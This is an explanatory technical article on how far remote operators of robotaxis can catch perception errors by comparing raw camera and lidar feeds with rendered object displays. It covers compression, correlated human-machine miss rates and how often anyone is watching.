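# Raw Sensor Feeds Shown Beside Rendered Perception as a Check on Missing or Misclassified Objects

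## What operators see and which perception errors a raw feed can expose

An automated vehicle or mobile robot steers by a model of its surroundings, which its software builds from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanning laser that measures distances). The people who supervise it can often see both a raw feed and rendered perception of the same street. The raw feed consists of camera images or lidar points that software has not yet interpreted as objects. Rendered perception is a computer drawing of the vehicle's model, usually with boxes or simple figures for the detected cars and pedestrians, set on a map of the lanes. If the camera shows something lying in the road and the drawing shows clear asphalt, the perception software has probably missed it.

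The comparison's usefulness depends on which errors it can reveal and on what a given operator's screen shows.

### A ladder in the lane

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) divides automated driving into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing covers the sensors and the perception software. Planning chooses a behaviour, a path and then a trajectory, and acting follows that trajectory with steering and brakes. Suppose a four-metre aluminium ladder lies flat across the lane, sixty metres ahead of a robotaxi. What happens to it in the sensing stage?

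Each sensor picks up something different. Zoox (2025), a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, writes in a guide to its test vehicles that lidar provides a live 3D representation of the surroundings, radar measures distance and velocity, and cameras identify road users and objects. The lidar gets a handful of returns from the ladder, a few centimetres above the road. The radar gets a stationary object's echo, much like that of a manhole cover. A camera 1.8 metres above the ground, with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, shows the ladder at sixty metres as a line about 120 pixels long and two or three pixels high. At fifteen metres the ladder is nearly 500 pixels long and about fifteen high, and most people would recognise it. At 50 km/h the car covers the 45 metres between those points in a little over three seconds.

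Next, the detection software searches each frame for the kinds of object it was trained to find and gives each candidate a box, a class and a score. The ladder can be lost at this step. Lidar software commonly removes points close to the road surface so that the road itself doesn't register as an obstacle, and this may also remove a ladder lying flat. The image detector may have been trained on few images of ladders and give this one a score below the threshold its engineers set.

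Tracking then links detections from one frame to the next, estimates speeds and discards detections that do not persist. A ladder that the detector picks up in one frame out of five may never become a track. The remaining tracks go onto the object list, where each entry has a class, a position, a size and a speed. The planner works from this list, usually together with a map of free space. The drawing program reads the same list and draws a figure on the screen for each entry.

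The drawing is made from the perception software's object list, so it cannot show an object the list lacks. Write s for the sensor data, f for the perception software and g for the drawing program, so that the operator looks at g(f(s)). Let s₁ be the data from a road with a ladder on it and s₂ the data from the same road without the ladder. If the software misses the ladder and everything else comes out the same, then f(s₁) = f(s₂), so g(f(s₁)) = g(f(s₂)). The two drawings are identical, and neither closer inspection nor better graphics would reveal the ladder. The camera image does not pass through f, so it can differ between the two cases.

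The raw feed will not differ from the rendered view if the same cause has degraded both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes heavy smoke hiding a fire scene from an empty Zoox vehicle, which drove into the scene before braking. An operator would probably have learned little more from a camera image of that smoke.

Some drawings show more than the object list, so another assumption of the argument does not always hold. Majstorović and colleagues describe a display that includes a grid map, in which the software divides the ground into cells and marks each one free or occupied. A ladder that the detector does not identify may still show up as a few occupied cells, which the operator sees as an unexplained patch in the lane.

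The vehicle may also react to objects that aren't on any list the operator can see. The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox runs a separate collision checker with its own perception, which can veto the main system's planned trajectory. If the checker detected the ladder but the main system did not, a display drawn from the main system's object list would show the car braking for no apparent reason. Designers may also leave small static objects off the display to reduce clutter, so an object that perception handled correctly can seem to be missing when the operator compares the display with the raw feed.

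### How each error looks in the two views

An omission is a real object that is absent from the object list. For example, the camera picture shows a ladder where the drawing shows bare road. The drawing gives no cue about where to look, so the operator has to find the ladder in the feed first and then notice that it is missing from the drawing. A good rendering also leaves out many things on purpose, such as leaves, litter and shop signs, so absence alone doesn't prove an error. Someone has to judge whether the missing object matters to the drive.

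In a misclassification, the software detects an object but assigns it the wrong class or state. If the software classifies a ladder as a flattened cardboard box that is safe to drive over, the rendering still shows an object in the right place, so the two views agree at a glance. The raw feed exposes the error only if the rendering also shows the object's class. If every static object is drawn as the same grey block, the operator can't tell from comparing the views that the ladder was misclassified.

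Object states are worse in this respect, since the display may use the same figure for a parked bus and a school bus with its stop sign out. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the people who assist automated vehicles from a distance, describes a case in which a person got the state wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus with an extended stop sign after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The senator's office does not report what was on the assistant's screen, but it raises the possibility that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture.

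The list can also give an object the wrong position, and how visible this is depends heavily on the direction of the error. With the camera from the ladder example, if the list places an object thirty metres away three metres too far to the side, it is off by about 180 pixels. If the list places it three metres too far ahead, the point where it touches the road shifts by about ten pixels. It is hard to judge range from a flat picture. Lidar points seen from above would show both errors equally well, because lidar measures distance directly.

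A delay between the video and the drawing can look like a perception error. If the video lags the drawing by 300 milliseconds, a car crossing at ten metres per second appears three metres away from its box, even though the perception system has located it correctly. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the robotaxi company Motional put the delay from vehicle to operator at 300 milliseconds. That figure is for the whole link and doesn't measure the gap between the two streams, but it suggests how large the gap could be on a display that fails to synchronise them.

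The last type is the phantom object, an entry on the object list that matches nothing relevant in the world. The drawing shows an obstacle and the feed shows empty road. This is the easiest of the four types to check, since the drawing marks where to look and a vehicle that stops for a phantom gives somebody a reason to look. Majstorović and colleagues describe a concept by Feiler and Diermeyer for this situation. The vehicle transmits its object list and grid map, and the operator views them in 3D with the video laid over them. The operator draws a polygon around the suspect detection and approves it, and the driving software then treats the area as free space or as an obstacle. The concept also covers detections of real things too slight to matter. However, video that looks empty is weaker evidence than it seems, because wire and clear plastic are hard to see on camera.

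### Remote assistants, remote drivers and safety drivers

Who compares the raw feed with the rendered perception, and what they use to do it, varies by job. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual definitions, which come from J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The standard's "dynamic driving task" includes detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, controlling steering and speed, and making the vehicle conspicuous with its lights. In remote assistance, a person at a distance supplies information or advice when a situation calls for it, while the vehicle keeps performing the whole task. In remote driving, the person performs part or all of the task in real time. Majstorović and colleagues add remote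 monitoring, in which a person watches and can do very little beyond, say, triggering an emergency stop.

The distinction between assisting and driving is awkward to apply to perception errors. Bogdoll and colleagues note that remote assistance may include classifying objects, but add in a footnote that the assistant cannot give the vehicle that classification, because detecting objects is part of the driving task, which the vehicle must perform entirely by itself.

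In practice people seem to ignore the difficulty. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* for MITRE, an American research organisation, using data from two operations centres. They treat identifying objects as a routine task, in which the assistant may confirm a class the vehicle proposes or identify the object outright.

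The engineer Philip Koopman disagrees, arguing in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a single additional input can be enough to make someone a driver. He thinks a case could be made that Waymo's vehicles drop to Level 2, where a human must supervise, for some tens of seconds whenever they request help. The dispute is mostly about legal responsibility, but it also affects what the screen should show. A person responsible for saying what an object is needs to see the sensor data, because a rendering shows only what the software concluded.

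In the simplest form of remote driving, which Majstorović and colleagues call direct control, the vehicle sends sensor data over a mobile network and the operator sends back steering and pedal commands. The driver has only the feed and isn't using it to check anything else, so an object list that omits a ladder in the road doesn't affect the drive. The omission matters under shared control, where software overrides the remote driver to prevent a collision. That software works from an object list or a map of free space, so it would let the driver run over a ladder missing from that list or map.

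Interactive path planning, a form of remote assistance, makes an omission easier to see. A program computes several candidate paths from a grid map and displays them in augmented reality, and the operator chooses one. If the ladder is missing from the grid, a proposed path may visibly cross it.

A safety driver sits in a test vehicle, watches the automation and takes over when it errs. The driver may also have a screen showing rendered perception, but gets an independent view mainly through the windscreen, with no camera, compression or mobile network in between. A remote operator sees only what the vehicle transmits, and has no other view of the ladder if it lies outside the transmitted pictures. Comparing driverless cars with airliners, Rudin and colleagues note that nobody aboard the car can take manual control, and that remote staff must rely on the sensor feeds or on the driving system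 itself.

Having a person follow the robotaxi in a second car is an arrangement between the two. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* relays a January 2026 report that Tesla appeared to do this in Austin. The follower sees the street directly, but from behind, so the robotaxi's body would hide a ladder lying in its lane.

### Displays in service

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) is the clearest published description of a display that shows both raw feeds and rendered perception. It lists live feeds from the exterior cameras, a 3D graphical representation of what the car perceives, and a way to rewind the feeds. Rewinding helps if a truck hides a ladder at the moment an agent connects but the picture from five seconds earlier shows it. In Waymo's own example, traffic cones at a building site stand in an unusual pattern, and the vehicle sends a request to confirm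 which lane they close. The software has presumably detected the cones, and the request concerns what they mean, which is a different problem from a missing object.

Waymo's newer accounts add little about the screens. *Advice, not control* (2026) refers readers back to the 2024 outline. It also mentions that Waymo tests its agents for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and that the agents respond to requests from vehicles without watching them continuously.

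In February 2026 Senator Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven American companies. None asked for a description of the display those staff use, and the companies differed considerably in how much they disclosed about it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains what the trucking company's remote specialists may do and mentions that Aurora records their sessions, but does not describe what they look at. James Owens, replying for Nuro, did not describe the display either, and argued that giving specific details of the technology could create security vulnerabilities or disclose proprietary information.

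Zoox's reply sounds more forthcoming. Christopher Nalevanko wrote in the company's letter that its tool lets remote staff "see what the ADS sees, hears, and actions it intends to take" (ADS stands for automated driving system). What the system "sees" could mean the camera images or a drawing of its object list, and of the two, only the camera images would show an object the system had missed. A later remark in the letter about a staff member's "visual or audio information" being stale establishes that staff receive some kind of pictures and sound. Displaying the planned action helps in either case, since a trajectory that runs through a visible ladder is hard to dismiss.

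Motional gives its agents access to exterior sensors and cameras only, with no view or sound from the cabin. Samuel Wempe, who signed Motional's letter, said the vehicle also sends situational context and a proposed plan with its request, but he did not specify whether the sensor data arrive as raw points or as detected objects. He reported that about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles and that the share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. These figures cover only the cases that reached an agent, and a ladder that the software never detected would not by itself have prompted a request.

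Nicole DuPuis wrote in a letter that May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, streams "raw data" to its agents and does not keep it after the session. She did not specify which sensors the data comes from. She also wrote that the company records the agents' screens for training and internal improvement. These recordings could be valuable after an incident because they preserve what the agent had in view.

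Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive its cars directly from a remote location. Karen Steakley wrote in Tesla's reply that they can take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and never above 10 mph. Video, audio and telemetry pass between the car and the remote centres. She did not describe the screen layout or say whether the screens show a rendering of the car's perception. An operator moving a stuck car slowly forward would rely on the video either way.

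Remote driving may be more common in China. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use actual teleoperation, which would mean their operators drive from the camera feed. That account is second-hand and does not establish what else the operators see.

Researchers have also proposed displays. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a workspace by Schrank and co-authors with six monitors in two rows of three and a touchscreen. The top row shows live video, and the bottom row shows the vehicle's technical state, incoming requests and a map. The assistant sets waypoints and trajectories on the touchscreen, which shows a detailed view of the area immediately around the vehicle. If that view comes from the object list, the ladder would appear in the live video but not on the touchscreen where the assistant draws the path.

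## How far the feed is independent of the system it checks

An operator comparing the video with the rendered view can catch a ladder the perception software missed only if the ladder is visible in the video. Both views usually start from the same cameras, and the video then goes through a good deal of its own processing before it reaches the screen. Some of that processing may depend on the perception software the operator is trying to check.

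### From the lens to the operator's screen

Processing starts in the camera, where a controller sets how long the sensor gathers light and how much to amplify the signal. If the ladder lies in the shadow of a bridge on a bright day, an exposure that suits the sunlit road can leave the shadow nearly black. An image processor then reduces noise and compresses a wide range of brightness into the narrower range of a monitor. Perception software may read the image before this compression, in which case it has detail from the shadow that the operator never sees.

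The vehicle can't send everything. The front camera from the ladder example, with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 12 bits each and 30 frames a second, produces about 750 megabits per second, and a mobile connection may have room for five. *Adaptive Video Configuration and Bitrate Allocation for Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) gives a simple rule for sharing out what there is. The operator selects a region of interest in each camera's picture or switches the camera off. Each camera's demand is its full bitrate times the fraction of its pixels that the operator selected, and the cameras then divide the predicted capacity in proportion to their demands:

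allocated bitrate = predicted capacity × (this camera's demand ÷ sum of all demands)

In one example, the front, left and rear cameras have full rates of 6, 3 and 3 megabits per second, and the predicted capacity is 5. The operator keeps the whole front picture and half of the left one, and turns the rear camera off. The demands are then 6, 1.5 and 0, so the front camera gets 4 megabits per second, the left one gets 1 and the rear one gets nothing. The feed no longer shows a ladder behind the car. But the gap comes from the operator's choice, and there is no particular reason for it to coincide with the objects that the software missed.

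Fitting 750 megabits into 4 requires heavy compression. A video encoder predicts each block of pixels from its neighbours or the previous frame, describes the prediction error as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern. The rounding usually removes fine patterns first. The distant ladder is nearly all fine detail, so it can disappear into the asphalt and reappear only when the car is much closer.

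The encoder also has very little time. Dror and Hadar (2024), in *Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles*, put the longest tolerable delay for the whole remote-driving loop at 175 milliseconds, which leaves roughly 100 milliseconds between lens and monitor. The encoder therefore has to keep each frame within its bit budget and can't use bits saved on a simple frame for a crowded one. Remote assistance is less demanding. According to *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), a report from BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, small amounts of data can be enough for giving a vehicle advice, while continuous remote driving with high-resolution video places far greater demands on the connection. A link that suits an assistant's ordinary work may therefore be too slow to carry video clear enough to show an object such as a ladder.

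Lidar data has the same size problem. A raw scan in SemanticKITTI, a public collection of labelled scans, has around 120,000 points and takes up about 3,200 kilobytes, according to *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data* (2025). At ten scans a second, that comes to 256 megabits per second. In *Teleoperated Driving*, Bragato and colleagues (2025) assume smaller scans of 1 megabyte at 30 a second, which gives 240 megabits per second.

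One way to shrink a scan is to store each coordinate with fewer bits. Draco, a Google compression program that appears in several of these studies, allows between 1 and 14 bits. For a scan that spans 200 metres, 14 bits give steps of about 1 centimetre and 10 bits about 20 centimetres. At 10 bits, the points from a ladder lying flat will probably round to the same height as the asphalt.

*Hybrid Point Cloud Semantic Compression for Automotive Sensors* (2021) proposes a more selective method. The neural network RangeNet++ classifies every lidar point, the vehicle deletes points in classes that matter less for safety, and Draco compresses the rest. In the version that *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data* describes, the milder setting removes the road and background, and the stronger one also removes buildings, vegetation and traffic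 signs.

Suppose the network labels the few returns from a ladder on the road as road surface. The vehicle deletes all road points before it sends the point cloud, so the operator gets a cloud that looks raw but doesn't contain the ladder. The gap wouldn't look odd, because the rest of the road surface is missing too.

### The branch point

The branch point is the stage at which the operator's data separates from the perception software's data. Let c be all the processing before it, including whatever happens at the lens, and k the cropping, compression and transmission that only the operator's copy goes through. The software's object list is then f(c(s)), where s now stands for the light and laser echoes that arrive at the vehicle, and the operator's feed is k(c(s)). The feed can expose the error if f loses the ladder and k preserves it, but not if c loses the ladder, because both views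 then show clear road.

Mud on the lens, glare from a low sun, and a blind spot that no camera covers all belong to c. The feed still has some use against mud and glare, since an operator can usually see a brown smear or a white patch, even if not what lies behind it. A blind spot leaves no trace in the feed. Giving the operator a separate camera would move the branch point ahead of the lens and solve the mud problem, but glare would still affect both cameras.

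The object list usually draws on lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the video feed can be worse than the list. In strong glare, the list may correctly include a pedestrian who doesn't appear in the video. To the operator, this looks just like a phantom object. With the Feiler and Diermeyer concept from the previous section, an operator who trusted the video could mark the pedestrian's position as free space.

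Designs differ widely in where the feed branches off from the system it checks. Majstorović and colleagues describe a 2013 remote-driving system by Gnatzig and co-authors that sends video together with a grid map built from laser measurements. The video and the map come from different sensors, so a dirty camera lens does not affect the map.

At the other extreme is a 2018 demonstration by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. According to innovations-report's *Remote-control for highly automated vehicles*, the vehicle interpreted images from up to eight cameras, along with lidar data, in its own environment model. To save bandwidth, it sent only greatly reduced metadata to the operator, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals. If the operator had only this metadata, the feed was taken after the perception software had processed the sensor data, and the operator had nothing to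 check the model against.

In the set-up that Bragato and colleagues study, the vehicle compresses its lidar scans and sends them to a remote unit at the mobile base station, which reconstructs them and searches for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Anyone who looked at the reconstructed scans would see the same input as the detector, already damaged by compression and transmission. The rounding that flattened the ladder would have moved from k to c, where comparing the views can't reveal it.

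In May Mobility's letter to Senator Markey, "raw data" could mean a stream that branches off at the sensor or one that has already been heavily filtered. A reader would need a diagram of the data path showing every filter to know which errors the comparison can reveal.

### Video coding that follows the detector

Splitting the feed off early doesn't guarantee its independence, because the perception software's output can still control how the feed is compressed. This happens in region-of-interest coding, where the encoder uses more bits for the parts of the picture that seem important.

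The system proposed by Dror and Hadar uses a standard encoder (HEVC, also called H.265) that cuts each frame into blocks of up to 64 by 64 pixels. A setting called the quantisation parameter controls how coarsely the encoder rounds each block. The car's computer sorts the blocks into three tiers by content. The top tier contains traffic signs and lights, and the middle tier contains other things a remote driver needs, such as roads, lane markings, cars and pedestrians. Blocks that contain only sky, vegetation or buildings are background and get the coarsest rounding.

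Compared with an earlier two-tier version, this improved the quality of signs and lights by up to 5.5 decibels without reducing the quality of the middle tier. If the decibels refer to peak signal-to-noise ratio, the usual measure, a gain of 5.5 means the mean squared error fell by a factor of about 3.5.

Dror and Hadar list several ways for the car to decide which blocks are important, and each has a quite different effect on a missed object. One is to run an object detector and favour the blocks that overlap its boxes. If the detector misses a ladder, the ladder has no box, so the encoder treats its blocks as background and blurs the part of the feed that the operator needs to catch the error.

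Another is semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class. A network that fails to recognise the ladder will most likely label its pixels as road, which belongs to the middle tier, so the ladder stays fairly sharp. A pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a hedge would be less sharp if the network labelled the pedestrian as vegetation, because those blocks would then be treated as background.

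The remaining option is to allocate bits by lidar distance. Blocks that show nearby surfaces get more bits regardless of how the classifier labels them, which keeps the feed largely independent of the detector. A designer who wanted to use detector boxes could get part of the same benefit by setting a minimum quality for every block on or beside the planned path.

The way the method works implies that it blurs missed objects, but Dror and Hadar did not measure this. Their driving scenes come from the Cognata simulator, and the class map they show is the simulator's ground truth, which contains no missed objects. Testing the method with a real detector's mistakes would be fairly easy.

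There is little sign so far that anyone uses detector-driven coding in service. *Adaptive Video Configuration and Bitrate Allocation for Teleoperated Vehicles* reports a trial on an actual teleoperated driving system, but there the operator picks the regions. Neither Waymo's outline of its display nor the companies' letters to Senator Markey establish how any fleet encodes its video. For now detector-driven coding is a proposal, but it is sensible to ask a supplier whether its system uses it.

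### How often both miss the same object

Even if the feed branches off early and the video is unaltered, the operator and the software may miss or misclassify the same objects, because some objects, such as a grey ladder on wet asphalt at dusk, are hard to see.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled this problem mathematically. They drew on work in software reliability, where engineers had found that two programs written separately still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. They studied breast-cancer screening, in which a computer marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient.

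Let m(x) be the chance that the software misses object x and h(x) the chance that the operator does. Assume for the moment that for any one object the two fail independently, so the chance that both miss it is m(x)h(x). Averaged over all the objects that vehicles meet, the joint miss rate is

E[m·h] = E[m]·E[h] + Cov(m,h)

where E stands for the average and Cov for the covariance. The covariance is positive if the objects that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for people. Multiplying the two average miss rates gives the right answer only if it is zero.

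The figures in this table are invented to show how large the effect can be.

| Objects | Share | Software misses (m) | Operator misses (h) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| All | 100% | 0.0059 | 0.068 | 0.0025 |

Multiplying the average miss rates, 0.0059 × 0.068, gives a joint rate of about 0.0004. The true joint rate, 0.0025, is six times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the hard objects. This operator misses under 7% of objects overall but 43% of those the software has missed (0.0025 divided by 0.0059). Only the 43% figure matters for the check, but a company that tested its operators on ordinary traffic scenes would measure the overall rate.

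The covariance can also be negative, when the objects that are hard for the software are easy for people. If both averages stay the same but the operator's miss rate is 0.02 on those objects and 0.073 on everything else, the joint miss rate drops to about 0.00017, and the operator catches 97% of the software's misses. A ladder in daylight might be one such object, since the software may have trained on few ladders and every adult knows what one looks like. Strigini and colleagues similarly argue that a cancer screening tool could be very useful if it is unusually good at the cancers human readers find hardest, even if it does much worse on most others.

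The same formula covers failures that occur before the branch point. Objects hidden by mud on the one camera that supplies both views can be added to the table as a class with m and h equal to 1. If only one object in a thousand belongs to this class, the joint miss rate rises from 0.0025 to 0.0035.

The assumption that the reader and the computer fail independently on any given object is weak. Strigini and colleagues think it plausible if the reader examines the X-ray before seeing the computer's marks, but they doubt that readers keep to this procedure. Because seeing the marks may change how the reader searches, the paper switches to a model in which the reader's chance of failing depends on whether the computer has failed.

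They illustrate the model with made-up numbers of a realistic size. In ordinary use, 90% of the cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. The computer misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Its result hardly affects the reader on easy cases, where the reader misses 14% of cancers when the computer succeeds and 18% when it fails. On difficult cases, the reader misses 40% when the computer succeeds and 90% when it fails. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of the cancers. Reducing the computer's miss rate on easy cases to a tenth of its original value lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. If the computer missed nothing, the reader would still miss 16.6%.

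In a screening clinic, the reader's verdict is final, so a reader can overlook a cancer that the computer had marked. A vehicle brakes for a detected ladder whether or not an operator has noticed it, so on omissions the operator matters only when the software has failed. The joint miss formula therefore fits vehicles better than the clinic it was written for, as long as h(x) means the operator's miss rate on object x when the screen also shows a drawing that leaves x out. That rate may well be higher than the miss rate with the feed alone, if people search less carefully when a display has already marked things for them.

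Two of the paper's warnings also apply here. The first is that the mix of cases in a trial can differ from the mix in service. In the invented driving example, the joint miss rate doubles if the share of hard objects rises from 10% to 20%, as it might on a winter evening. The second is against reading too much into records. If a fleet's logs show that operators overlook most of what the software overlooks, the operators may be relying on the drawing, or the objects may be hard for everyone to spot. The logs alone aren't enough to tell which, but showing operators the same scenes without the drawing would be.

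### Whether people and vision models fail on the same images

The sign and size of the covariance are matters of fact, and vision researchers have a measure that comes close to it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call it error consistency. Two observers, human or machine, classify the same images. Let c_obs be the share of images on which they are either both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, chance alone would produce agreement on a share

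c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the excess over chance, scaled so that perfect agreement gives 1:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of zero means that the errors coincide no more often than chance predicts.

Geirhos and colleagues used images that give people and networks some trouble, such as line drawings, silhouettes and pictures in which one object has the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. On the pictures with swapped textures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network of a quite different design, built to imitate the primate brain.

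A person seems to be a more useful check than a second network reading the same cameras, because the second network would tend to repeat the first one's errors and a person would make different ones. But the contrast between networks and people isn't always large. On the image set in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), κ between networks averaged 0.23, about the same as between two monkeys. That paper also attributes part of the low agreement between people and networks to their different accuracies.

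A low κ is easy to misread in any case. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show that it can be rewritten in terms of the covariance:

κ = 2·Cov / (1 − c_exp)

The covariance between the two observers' chances of being right equals the covariance between their chances of missing, so the same calculation works for the invented driving example. With accuracies of 99.4% and 93.2%, a covariance of 0.0021 and a c_exp of 0.927, κ is about 0.06. That is slightly less than the figure for people and ResNet-50, but the operator and detector in the example jointly miss six times as many objects as they would if their errors were independent. When errors are rare, κ can be just above zero even though the overlap is serious.

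The reason is that unequal accuracies cap κ. In the example, if the operator missed every object that the software missed, κ would be only 0.15. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, describe this cap and note that κ is always zero when exactly one of the two observers makes no mistakes. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy near 75% and never above 90%. A driving detector in normal service is far outside that range.

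The same paper estimates the uncertainty in the earlier measurements by repeatedly resampling the trials. Even with 400 trials, the margin of error spans about 0.2 on the κ scale, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that earlier studies reported. When all the data are pooled, that gap remains, but many of the rankings between models are no longer supported.

More recent models agree with people more often. On *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted test images, agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, raised one model's agreement from 0.28 to 0.37 just by blurring its input. They attribute this to the short time people had to view the images, since human vision also loses fine detail in a 200-millisecond glance. An operator who studies a still picture for ten seconds may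 agree with the software more or less than these figures imply.

In August 2026 Athreya and Malladi published results for 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. Agreement between pairs of people averaged a κ of 0.49. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers, and four of those matched or exceeded the human level of agreement, with values up to 0.59. The other thirty stayed below it, typically at around 0.38. Human pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so the choice of person to watch the feed could matter as much as the choice of model for the car.

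These researchers mostly treat closer agreement with people as progress, since they want models that resemble human vision. For a raw-feed check, closer agreement is a drawback unless the model also makes fewer errors, because the operator is less likely to catch errors that people also tend to make. The figures from 2020 to 2026 do not establish a trend, because the images differ from study to study and silhouettes already produced closer agreement than the other altered images in 2020.

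These tests measure only misclassifications, because each picture contains one object and the observer has to name it. They don't measure omissions on a road, where an observer viewing a street scene over a compressed link might have to find a thin grey line without knowing whether there is one.

A direct measurement would be feasible. At the joint miss rate in the invented example, a researcher who showed operators randomly chosen objects would need about 4,000 objects to expect ten joint misses. If the researcher used only objects that the software is known to have missed, and showed operators the feed alone, about 24 would be enough. Finding those 24 would take the most work, since someone has to label the recordings without relying on the software that missed them.

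## Whether anyone is looking when an object is missed

An operator can catch the ladder only while looking at the feed, and the miss rates in the previous section apply to operators who are already looking. Most robotaxi companies don't connect a person to a car until the car sends a request, and missing a ladder would not by itself trigger one.

### Why a missed object prompts no request

The software decides whether to request help by applying a rule, r, to what it has already computed, such as the object list, the planned path and its confidence in both. In the notation of the first section, the road with the ladder and the road without it give the same output, f(s₁) = f(s₂), so r(f(s₁)) = r(f(s₂)). The car therefore requests help on the road with the ladder only if it would also have requested it on the empty road.

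Real software computes more than an object list. The detector may have given the ladder a score just below the threshold, or the grid map may contain a few occupied cells that match no object. A rule that used this information could bring in a person even if the ladder never reached the list. The companies that wrote to Senator Markey described their rules only in general terms, so it is hard to tell whether any of them uses such a rule.

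A misclassified object is slightly more likely than a missed one to be brought to a person's attention, because the software has detected it and may have low confidence in its class. In Austin, for example, a Waymo car sent a remote agent a query about whether an object was a school bus with active signals, according to *Senate Report*, an article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. If the software has high confidence in the wrong class, however, it has no more reason to send a query than if it had missed the object.

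### What the companies told Senator Markey

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, was the most explicit, writing that remote agents are "not passively monitoring" any vehicle or group of vehicles. Agents wait in a pool until the system matches one with a request. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the issue before an agent answers. About 70 agents are on duty for more than 3,000 cars, so they could not watch every car at once.

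Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests. Steakley wrote that internal software assigns each connection and that operators do not connect to cars at will. Either the driving software or a rider can request help, so a passenger who sees the ladder, or feels the car run over it, can call even if the software missed it.

Zoox's letter is harder to interpret. Nalevanko wrote that the remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but that its members are not "in the loop" until they receive a request. Both statements could be true if monitoring means following each car's position and status on a map, but he did not explain what it involves.

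Aurora's specialists respond to triggers from the truck, and Nuro's assistants support vehicles that encounter uncertainty or something unusual. Motional's car typically stops before it sends a request. May Mobility might be an exception, since DuPuis mentioned the rate at which its team "initiates sessions". This could mean agents can open a feed without a request, or it could just be loose wording.

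The companies had a reason to stress how little their cars depend on people, so their staff may watch more than the letters suggest. School Bus Fleet reported that all seven declined to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out for what share of driving time someone is watching the feed.

Some invented figures show why the share matters. Suppose a car sends one request an hour and the agent keeps the feed open for thirty seconds. That is probably longer than usual, since McNamara wrote that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. The feed is then open for about 0.83% of the drive. The operator in the previous section's table caught 57% of the objects the software missed. If the software's misses were spread evenly over the hour, this operator would catch 0.83% × 57% of them, or about one in 210.

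The misses are probably not spread evenly. A building site or a crash can confuse the planner and also leave unusual objects in the road, so requests and misses may often occur in the same places. If a fifth of the misses happened while a session was open, the operator would catch about 11% of all misses.

### What an agent can catch after a request

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a double-parked van and proposes to drive around it, and the ladder lies just beyond the van. The car requested help because of the van, but the agent who checks the proposed path against the video has a good chance of seeing the ladder. This is close to the best case for catching a missed object, because the agent can study the video before the car reaches the ladder. Wempe wrote that Motional's interactions typically take place while the car is stationary or moving very slowly.

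Some of Waymo's other requests are simple checks of whether the cabin is occupied or clean, so an agent answering one has no reason to look at the road. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which may discourage them from looking beyond the car's question.

Rewinding the feed, which Waymo offered in its 2024 outline, shows what happened before the request. If the car has stopped after a bump, the earlier footage may show what it hit. This is too late to prevent the impact, but it could help the next car on that street.

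Waymo has a separate alert for confirming a collision, designed to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds. When the car has missed an object, this alert may be the first thing that prompts anyone to look. But the alert depends on the car registering the impact, which it might not do with something as flat as a ladder.

Reviewing sessions afterwards has a similar gap. Interiano wrote that Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and Tesla audits a sample of its operators' help-request cases. If a vehicle runs over a ladder between two requests, neither review would include it. Engineers would have to find it in the vehicle's logs.

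### The time available at 50 km/h

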